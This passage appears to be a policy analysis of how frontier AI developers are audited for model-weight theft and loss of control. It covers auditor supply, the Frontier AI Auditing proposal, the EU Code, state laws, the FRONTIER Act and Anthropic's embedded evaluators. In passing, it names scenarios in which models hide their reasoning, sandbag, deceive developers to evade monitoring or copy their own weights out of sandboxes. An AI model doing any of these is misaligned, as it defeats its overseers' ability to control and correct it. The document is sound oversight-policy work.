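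If an overseer assigns the auditors at random, the chance that a single auditor is lenient falls to 20 per cent, and the chance that two separate auditors are both lenient falls to 4 per cent. Taking the choice away from the developer makes far more difference than adding a second auditor. The overseer could also require the developer to explain publicly why it ended either contract, and could let the dismissed auditor brief its successor.

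When a lead auditor pays the specialists, they depend on the lead's approval more than the developer's. This protects them from pressure by the developer if the lead is independent, but a lead that isn't independent can leave out an inconvenient specialist or soften the findings in the final report. Specialists should therefore have the right to send their own findings to the overseer.

### A few hundred evaluators

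Random assignment requires several qualified auditors, and there may not be enough for loss-of-control audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff, but it is part of a government.

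Money has become less of an obstacle since then. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The budget of AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, gives a very rough idea of what this could buy. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $71 million would support about 50 people for three years. METR also has to pay for security and experiments, so it may be able to afford fewer.

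Hiring those people is harder. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge needed, and that AI companies often lure them away with generous offers. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the pool further, because many experts own shares in a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclose their holdings. Recent employees of a developer could work on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills and could use the income.

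Legal risk may keep other auditors away. A small organisation that criticises a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could face a lawsuit that costs more than all its audits bring in. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. They propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against a rule that leaves neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm.

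Security auditing is a much larger and older profession. Many firms issue SOC 2 reports, certify companies to ISO/IEC 27001 and run penetration tests, and some frontier developers already use these services. But Brundage and colleagues say that outside checks of AI-specific security, such as the protection of model weights, remain far less developed.

### If one profession did the other's work

A large security firm might also offer to audit loss-of-control risk. It would probably do parts of the work well, such as checking whether a test environment has an open connection to the internet or an agent has more permissions than its task requires. METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring resembled the break-in tests these firms routinely perform.

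The firm would have more trouble with questions about the model, such as whether it had recognised a test or learned to hide its reasoning. It could hire people who know how to investigate such questions, but it would be recruiting from the same few hundred evaluators as everyone else, and the total supply would grow only if the firm trained new ones.

By contrast, evaluators who took over security audits would have too little security expertise. METR's incidents involved a faulty login check, a key without a spending limit and an exposed database, all ordinary problems for a security professional. METR relied on Calif to help investigate them, and says in a job advertisement that security is only now becoming a dedicated team. Needing outside help is normal, and METR deserves credit for publishing its mistakes, but an organisation still building its own security team is not ready to certify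 a developer's defences against state attackers.

Using evaluators for routine security checks would also waste scarce skills. If 200 qualified evaluators each spent a third of their time checking how quickly software updates were installed, loss-of-control audits would lose the equivalent of about 67 people. Security auditors could do much of the work on access, isolation and logs, which would leave evaluators more time for the models.

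The limited supply of specialists is therefore only a weak reason to use a single auditor with staff from both professions, since forming one doesn't create any new specialists. It is a much stronger reason not to have several auditors assess the same risk. If each loss-of-control team needed six evaluators all year, eight developers would need 48 people for one team each, and 144 for three independent teams each, which might be half of everyone who does this work.

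### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues address secrecy, conflicts of interest and the supply of auditors in the most detailed published design for audits of frontier developers. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. These organizations might gain work if governments adopted the design. AVERI says it does not intend to conduct audits itself, but its donors include Fathom and an insurer that writes standards for AI.

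The design covers four categories of risk. *Intentional misuse* includes help with cyberattacks and weapons. *Unintended system behaviour* ranges from an agent mistakenly deleting important files to loss of control. *Information security* covers sabotage and the theft of models, research secrets and customers' data. *Emergent social phenomena* are harms that develop through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Theft and loss of control therefore fall into separate categories within a single system of audits.

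For each category, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Computing records matter because a large, unexplained use of computing power may mean the company has trained a model it hasn't mentioned.

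The argument for auditing whole companies is that accurate findings about one part can give a false picture of the rest. An auditor may examine the best-behaved model in a company that has many. A model that passed its test may become more dangerous after someone connects it to a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when an agent splits a harmful task into several harmless-looking requests. A company with a well-defended public service may leave its training systems exposed. This last example connects the two risks, because a favourable report on a model's safeguards is little evidence of what would happen after a theft.

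The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked and so how much confidence the audit provides. They are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong a developer's defences are. An audit at a high AAL could find, with great confidence, that a developer's defences are poor.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor still has to trust | Estimated cost |
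|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; several systems, internal records and interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
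| AAL-4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware itself | Very little, apart from methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be reached by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if funders invested quickly. METR's later investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it examined one question rather than the whole company.

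Higher levels provide more confidence but require more access, which increases the danger to secrets. AAL-4 would use several independently chosen teams, each with full access to the organisation. If each of three teams has the 5 per cent annual chance of a breach used earlier, the chance that at least one exposes everything rises to about 14 per cent a year (1 − 0.95³). AAL-4 auditors would need to protect their own files much better than auditors do in 2026.

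### Which arrangement the proposal amounts to

In the proposal, a lead auditor brings in other organisations where necessary and is responsible for the scope, conclusions and report. Brundage told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" with members from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. The accreditation programme would have separate endorsements for areas including alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity, so a lead auditor could see who is qualified for each part.

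A single non-profit body, whose standards a government approves, would oversee the auditors. It could inspect auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts. To prevent capture by one government or by the industry, several governments could appoint members of its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing.

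The proposal is for a lead auditor with specialists, under one overseer. Because a developer may already have a contract with a security-testing firm, Brundage and colleagues accept a separate contract as long as the lead auditor sees the firm's findings and makes sure the work leaves no gap between ordinary security and AI-specific security. Without that condition, the arrangement would be closer to separate auditors with one overseer.

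Brundage and colleagues recognise that this design can dilute responsibility when many organisations contribute. A lead auditor might sign a security chapter that nobody on its staff can judge. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. Having to sign gives the lead a reason to ask questions, but the lead still needs enough knowledge to understand the answers, so a lead auditor for both risks would need at least one senior person from each profession.

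Freedman's model also has one licensing system. As Scholl describes it, a participating developer must obtain certification from one of the licensed verifiers. That suggests a single auditor, or a lead auditor if the verifier hires specialists, although the model was not designed to answer whether audits should be separate or joint.

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Scholl argues for full separation, in which each risk has its own auditors and its own overseer. Apollo Research's suggestion that intelligence agencies might handle security audits comes closest, though the separate overseer is an inference. An advocate could argue that a single overseer under the industry's influence would weaken both audits, and that a civilian body with an international board could never receive the intelligence needed to judge defences against states. The second argument is hard to answer for audits at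 SL4 and above, because an intelligence agency would refuse to share its sources with a board on which several governments sit. But it applies to only part of the security audit, and a single overseer could accept an agency's signed result for that part while keeping responsibility for everything else.

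## What laws and public commitments require

No law or pledge on frontier AI settles whether one auditor should check for both theft and loss of control. But laws and pledges affect the choice indirectly by specifying which subjects a developer must cover, which auditors it may hire and which officials read the results.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

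Illinois enacted its frontier AI law, SB 315, in summer 2026. The law's yearly audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In autumn 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit.

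The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it in July. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary pledge. According to the National Law Review, it carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

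| Text | Theft of models | Loss of control | One auditor or several | What the auditor must know | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, under its security commitment | Yes, as one of four named risks | Outside model evaluators, plus outside security reviewers in some cases | Evaluators need expertise in the risk; nothing specific for security reviewers | The EU's AI Office |
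| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, within catastrophic risk | One auditor a year | Enough to be competent, under accepted auditing standards | The state's emergency agency and attorney general; the public gets a redacted copy |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Through an earlier law, SB 53 | Through SB 53 | Left open | Standards for verifiers; the experts were to advise on standards for audits | SB 53 requires no audit, so no fixed recipient |
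| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, within catastrophic risk | No audit required; developers describe their use of third parties | Not specified | No audit report; developers publish their frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for nonpublic weights | Yes, within catastrophic risk | One responsible verifier, which may use subcontractors; also a yearly compliance auditor | Officials approve the verifier's staff; the compliance auditor needs access to AI safety expertise | The Commerce Department; the public gets a redacted copy |
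| White House Accord | Not named | Partly | "Auditor or evaluator", in the singular | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act keeps the thresholds in California's SB 53 and much the same list of scenarios: a model helps with weapons, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The bill covers a harm only if the developer contributes to it by developing, storing, using or deploying the model.

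This wording treats similar thefts differently. If a foreign company copies the weights to avoid the cost of training, the developer may lose something worth billions, but the model has done nothing on the list. If terrorists steal the same file and use it to make a pathogen, the theft probably falls under the definition, because "storage" covers a developer's poor protection of the file. If an unsupervised AI agent broke into a rival developer's systems and took its weights, the theft itself might count as a catastrophe.

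An audit of catastrophic risk alone could therefore leave out theft by a spy who wanted a cheap copy of the model or a research secret. The bill partly closes this gap with a second term, "critical safety incident", which has no minimum number of victims. It includes any unauthorised access to the weights, any loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Developers would have 72 hours to report any of these incidents to the same federal official.

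The EU uses the term "systemic risk" and doesn't set a minimum number of deaths. Its Code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A gradual loss of oversight could meet that definition before anyone was hurt. Theft isn't one of the four risks, but the Code lists vulnerability to theft as a source of systemic risk, so a developer has to consider it when assessing the four.

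### Illinois, New York and California

In Illinois, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. This requirement covers a spy who copies the weights, a saboteur who alters them and, arguably, a model that sends its own weights to an outside machine.

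Each year a third party will check whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this check as an audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements. The framework covers both theft risk and loss-of-control risk, so the audit does too. But a framework can be easy to comply with. If it promises only that a manager must approve everyone who can read the weights, the auditor can check the approvals, but 2,000 approved employees would meet the promise as well as 20.

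The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor could use established standards for security. No such standards exist for loss of control, so an auditor would probably rely on general rules about sampling and evidence, which don't help in judging whether a model has learned to hide its reasoning. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law's requirements for auditor competence as detailed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result.

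The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer sends the redacted report to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). IEMA-OHS also receives quarterly summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). One state office will therefore see reports on both risks, but only the public version of the audit. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

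New York and California leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Latham & Watkins notes that both states require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer could comply by describing one auditor for all risks or a different one for each. California's two new laws regulate the auditors, so SB 813's standards could in principle require different skills for security and for loss of control.

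The FRONTIER Act could undo much of this by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the bill targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin. California's auditor laws have a better chance of surviving, because they mainly put duties on auditors and the bill protects only developers. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois has also prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow a federal standard instead, if that standard matches the state's duties on risk assessment and outside audits.

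### The FRONTIER Act: one verifier for both risks

The federal bill combines the two risks more completely than any other text. It has two tiers, based on a developer's size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, including "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

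A "very large" developer, defined as one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, would need both an audit of whether it keeps its promises and a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The largest companies could therefore have two auditors, but each would cover both theft and loss of control.

Suppose a non-profit that tests models for deception wants to become a verifier. It applies to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with a plan that lists its methods, its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of everyone involved. Nobody on its staff can attack a data centre, so it names a specialist security firm as a subcontractor. The firm must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but the non-profit, as lead auditor, remains "fully responsible" for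 the assessment, and the Under Secretary oversees both.

Once it has a licence and a client, the verifier can ask for unredacted records, interviews and access to systems. The security firm might try to copy a dummy file of weights, while the non-profit studies the company's AI agents. The bill explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally, so the two teams can't limit themselves to public products.

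The verifier must then decide whether the company has reached "acceptable levels" of protection. The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $15 billion. The security firm's findings imply an expected loss of $10 billion from theft, perhaps a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the non-profit's imply $8 billion from loss of control.

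| Who compares the harm with the benefits | Expected harm | Expected benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security auditor alone | $10 billion | $15 billion | Pass |
| A loss-of-control auditor alone | $8 billion | $15 billion | Pass |
| One verifier for both | $18 billion | $15 billion | Fail |

Two auditors who never compared results could both approve a model that the law should reject. This is a good reason to make one organisation responsible for the final judgement, but that organisation need not do all the testing. An overseer could add up the figures from separate auditors just as well.

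The figures would be mostly guesswork. A security tester may know that a defence stops criminals but not states, but be unable to turn that into a yearly probability. The test also allows weaker protection as a model becomes more useful. If the expected benefits rose to $40 billion, the risk in the example could double and the model would still pass.

After the assessment, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on those plans, and by day 30 the developer must report to the Under Secretary. The cycle repeats at least every six months. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report that.

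If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier has a shorter deadline and must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, in most cases for up to 45 days at first. A verifier that covers both risks could make the referral without first arranging to share evidence with another auditor, which would be hard to do within 72 hours.

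The bill requires a compliance auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". It doesn't require the same for network security expertise, even though the audit covers the security of the weights. Officials license a verifier only if they find its whole plan adequate, so they could insist on both kinds of expertise. They could also require the verifier to protect its own systems, although the bill doesn't list this among the conditions for a licence.

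The verifier risks its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored it. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A careless verifier could therefore lose its business but would probably not have to compensate the victims.

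CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

### The EU Code: different rules for each kind of check

The Code has one appendix on outside model evaluators and another on security, and the two treat outsiders very differently.

| | Outside model evaluators | Outside security reviewers |
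|---|---|---|
| When a developer needs them | Normally always | "If internal expertise is inadequate" |
| Exceptions | The model is no riskier than one already assessed, or a proper search finds nobody qualified | The developer considers its own experts good enough |
| Required knowledge | Significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in testing models | None listed |
| Time and access | For most risks, at least 20 business days; access to the model's reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | None listed |
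| If no outsider takes part | The developer must explain why to the AI Office | No matching duty |

The drafters seem to have assumed that companies know more about computer security than about testing models, which is reasonable for a large technology company. But a developer with weak security is also less likely to notice that its expertise is inadequate. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions earlier discussions about making outside evaluation optional too, but the final version kept the requirement.

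A developer that wants to release a new model in Europe might first publish a call for loss-of-control evaluators and leave it open for 20 business days. The evaluators it chooses need expertise in that risk, so a team that knows only biological weapons wouldn't qualify. They test what the model can do when pushed to its limits, whether it underperforms on purpose, and whether its safeguards hold under attack. Their work is narrower than a full loss-of-control audit because they don't have to examine the whole company.

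For theft, the Code has the developer set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which is close to RAND's SL3. It covers states only if the developer counts them among its "other expected threat actors". The developer doesn't have to hire a firm to review its defences if it decides that its own experts can check them. The Code also asks for frequent break-in tests, but doesn't require outsiders to carry them out.

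Developers send the AI Office any outside reports on theft risk or loss-of-control risk, attached to their own report on the model. The Code doesn't forbid one firm from auditing both risks. It doesn't address the choice between separate and joint audits, but its separate rules for each risk suggest an arrangement closest to separate auditors with one overseer.

The boundary between the two checks is unclear when a model might copy itself out of the developer's systems. The Code counts AI models among "insider threats" and calls for sandboxes to stop them from doing this. Preventing self-copying is therefore a security matter, while the evaluators assess the model's ability and tendency to do it. Yet the Code's specific method for checking defences against insiders is "periodic personnel integrity testing", which can't show whether a sandbox will hold a model. A break-in test might, if the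 testers started from inside the sandbox.

A developer must report unauthorized copying of a model's weights to the EU AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The same deadline applies whether a person or the model itself copied the weights, so the developer doesn't have to determine whether the incident was a theft or an escape before reporting it.

The Code is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on internal models. It calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, but requires the report with the outside findings only when a model goes on the market. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the Code might never have required a report on it.

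### The Accord's missing details

The White House Accord calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that reads the reports. According to the National Law Review, the dangers named in the Accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or get into systems in unintended ways. The last of these is part of loss of control. "Cybersecurity" could include theft, but it more likely refers to attacks that a model could help carry out, because the list describes what companies should monitor in their models.

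A company could honour the Accord with one evaluator who never checks how the company protects its weights, or with two specialists. The Accord doesn't require the company to publish anything, so outsiders may be unable to tell which it chose. The signatories left room for stricter rules, writing that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Which public bodies deal with which risk

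Governments already divide the two subjects among their own agencies, though not always along the same line.

| Body | Part of | Main work related to frontier AI | Power over developers | Access to classified threat information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | The science and technology ministry | Tests models for misuse and loss of control | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Cleared staff who need it |
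| National Cyber Security Centre (Britain) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Advises on defences and helps after attacks | None specific to AI | Yes |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US) | The Commerce Department | Tests models, mainly for risks to national security | None; voluntary agreements | Cleared staff who need it |
| National Security Agency, NSA (US) | The Defense Department | Collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems | None specific to AI | Yes; it produces much of it |
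| AI Office (EU) | The European Commission | Oversees the AI Act's duties on systemic risk and model security | The Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines | Depends on what member states share |
| ENISA, the cybersecurity agency (EU) | An EU agency | Advises governments and prepares security certificates | None specific to AI | Depends on what member states share |

Britain comes closest to having separate bodies for loss-of-control risk and theft risk. The AI Security Institute studies how models behave, and the National Cyber Security Centre understands how states attack companies. They answer to different parts of government. Both can offer expertise, but neither has a legal duty to audit developers, so they do not amount to a system of oversight.

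In the EU, a single body, the AI Office, has formal authority over both risks. It can ask a developer about its models and defences, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model. ENISA can advise on security, but it isn't an intelligence agency, and European governments keep most of their knowledge of foreign spies to themselves.

The division is less settled in the United States. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes CAISI as focused largely on risks such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. CAISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the White House was considering having the NSA and other security officials review new models. Hatheway objected that such a review would depend on the intelligence community and the companies, and wanted research institutes independent of both to examine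 a wider range of harms.

An executive order followed in early June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies it as the order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as a turn towards overseeing the most powerful models, at least for their effects on national security. According to an unsigned blog post, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the order has the NSA develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If that is right, the tests will measure what a model can do to others but won't check whether a spy could steal it.

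The overseer also changed between drafts of the FRONTIER Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft had CAISI certify the verifiers and receive their audits. The July version gives that work to the new Under Secretary. Both versions put the Commerce Department, a civilian department, in charge of auditors for both risks, and neither it nor CAISI collects intelligence on foreign hackers.

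### Who may see classified information

To read classified threat reports, a person must have a security clearance and need the reports for official work. In the United States, a private firm normally needs a government agency to sponsor its clearance, and officials check whether foreigners own or control the firm. An auditor that a developer hires under an ordinary contract has no such sponsor, and a foreign auditor would find a clearance even harder to get.

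The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access to the developer's secrets but not to classified government information. It has no procedure for giving a verifier's staff security clearances, and it mentions classified material only when discussing notices to Congress about emergency orders. A verifier could therefore have to certify that defences against states are adequate without knowing what those states are doing. The Under Secretary could ask the NSA to review those defences, but the bill doesn't require it.

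American secrecy law could also weaken European oversight. The Code lets developers remove information from their reports to the AI Office where national security laws require it. If an American agency warned a developer about a foreign intelligence service's methods, the developer might have to leave out the reason for its new defences, and the AI Office would have to judge the defences without knowing that reason.

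As a partial solution for testing models, the Code mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are substitute tests that leave out the secret content. A developer can use one to find out whether a model can provide too much information about a weapon, without showing the tester the classified details. An intelligence agency could similarly provide attack scenarios for security audits with the classified details left out, but these would lack some of what makes a real attack hard to stop.

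### Should the law define who is competent?

Critics of loosely written audit rules worry that firms without the right expertise will sign the reports. For example, an accounting firm that has checked a developer's customer-data controls for years could hire one former model evaluator as a consultant, which might satisfy the FRONTIER Act's competence rule for compliance audits. The firm could then sign a report on both theft and loss-of-control risk, even though a single consultant can't properly examine how a company monitors thousands of AI agents.

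Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation takes experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. If the law doesn't require evaluators to have a particular skill, a developer under pressure to save money has little reason to pay for it. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have proposed one remedy in an open letter, under which companies would give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. The letter doesn't cover theft, but several groups would be less likely to miss what a single firm would overlook.

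Others fear that the law will lock in too much too soon. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, likes that the bill doesn't "freeze a single testing method into statute" and lets the government withdraw a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Both arguments are about testing methods, but they apply to qualifications too. A rule written in 2024 might have required experience in scoring models on fixed sets of questions. Such a rule would have favoured the wrong people for the Hugging Face investigation, where investigators had to work out why hundreds of agents were cooperating. Strict requirements could also exclude many of the few hundred people who do this work.

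Audit methods change quickly, but the subjects an auditor must understand, such as network defences or the effects of training on a model, change much more slowly. The EU Code asks for expertise without prescribing particular methods. As evidence, it suggests a doctorate, having developed a respected evaluation method, or three years of relevant work, and it accepts equivalent experience where a field is new. It could have included a similar provision for security reviewers.

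The FRONTIER Act would allow the same approach. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, which could require a qualified person to sign for each risk while leaving the choice of tests to the verifier. Under such a rule, a general firm could still lead the audit, but it would have to find a qualified person willing to sign for any risk it couldn't assess itself.

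## How AI developers divide the work today

No law in force yet specifies who must audit each risk, so developers choose their own auditors. The outside assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 study how models behave. Accounting firms, certification bodies and hired attackers check the companies' defences and report mainly to the companies and their customers.

The table gives examples of outside checks at five developers. Governments may also help some of them in confidence.

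| Developer | Checks relevant to theft | Checks relevant to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | METR's embedded team; alignment assessments planned with Accenture |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate; simulated attacks by the security firm SpecterOps | Embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Google DeepMind | SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini models | METR's assessment of AI agents in spring 2026; tests of Gemini 3 by Apollo Research |
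| Meta | A bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws | METR's assessment in spring 2026 |
| xAI | SOC 2 report on its services for businesses | A voluntary testing agreement with CAISI, mainly about national security |

The table's entries for theft are mostly general checks that any software company might buy, while those for loss of control are specific to AI but vary by company. METR's spring assessment covered every company in the table except xAI, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have announced embedded programmes on the scale described here.

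### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that the company is developing.

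| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None named |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee would have | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. An evaluator who hears about a failed experiment over lunch can then look for the records, which is hard for an outside evaluator working from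 prepared questions.

Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from evaluators. It fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them.

This restriction makes sense as a defence against theft, since a thief who has the weights also needs the architecture to run them. But architecture can matter for loss of control too. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning before writing anything down, its written reasoning would become a poorer record of how it reached an answer. METR could not inspect the design for such a change and would have to ask about it. A security auditor might approve of the restriction without considering how it limits METR's assessment.

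Anthropic also keeps the METR team apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. That limits what a thief could gain by breaking into METR, but the team's six members also get less help from their colleagues.

METR can publish its conclusions about the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, for fear of leaking trade secrets. CNA cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since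 become more open.

In the lowest tier, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. This is a check on misuse, and it shows that Anthropic doesn't expect METR to judge every catastrophic risk. For now, SecureBio can publish only what Anthropic allows, though Anthropic may give it more access and wider publication rights after the review.

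Anthropic justifies embedding evaluators by comparing them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so examiners need to be close enough to notice dangerous decisions early. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there by agreement. American regulators' teams at the largest banks also include information technology specialists, who work alongside the people examining lending and trading. On that model, someone who can judge defences against theft would work alongside METR's team.

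### The Accenture agreement

Anthropic's other main partner is the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

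If Accenture spread its share evenly, it would spend $200 million a year. At the rough cost per person derived earlier from AVERI's budget, that would pay for about 430 people, possibly more than the number of evaluators at specialised non-profits and government institutes in January 2026. Some of the money will presumably go on computing, and the supply of experts to hire is limited, but an investment of that size could pay to train many more.

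Accenture employs many security consultants, so it could plausibly offer a joint audit one day, but the tasks in the announcement don't include checking Anthropic's defences against theft.

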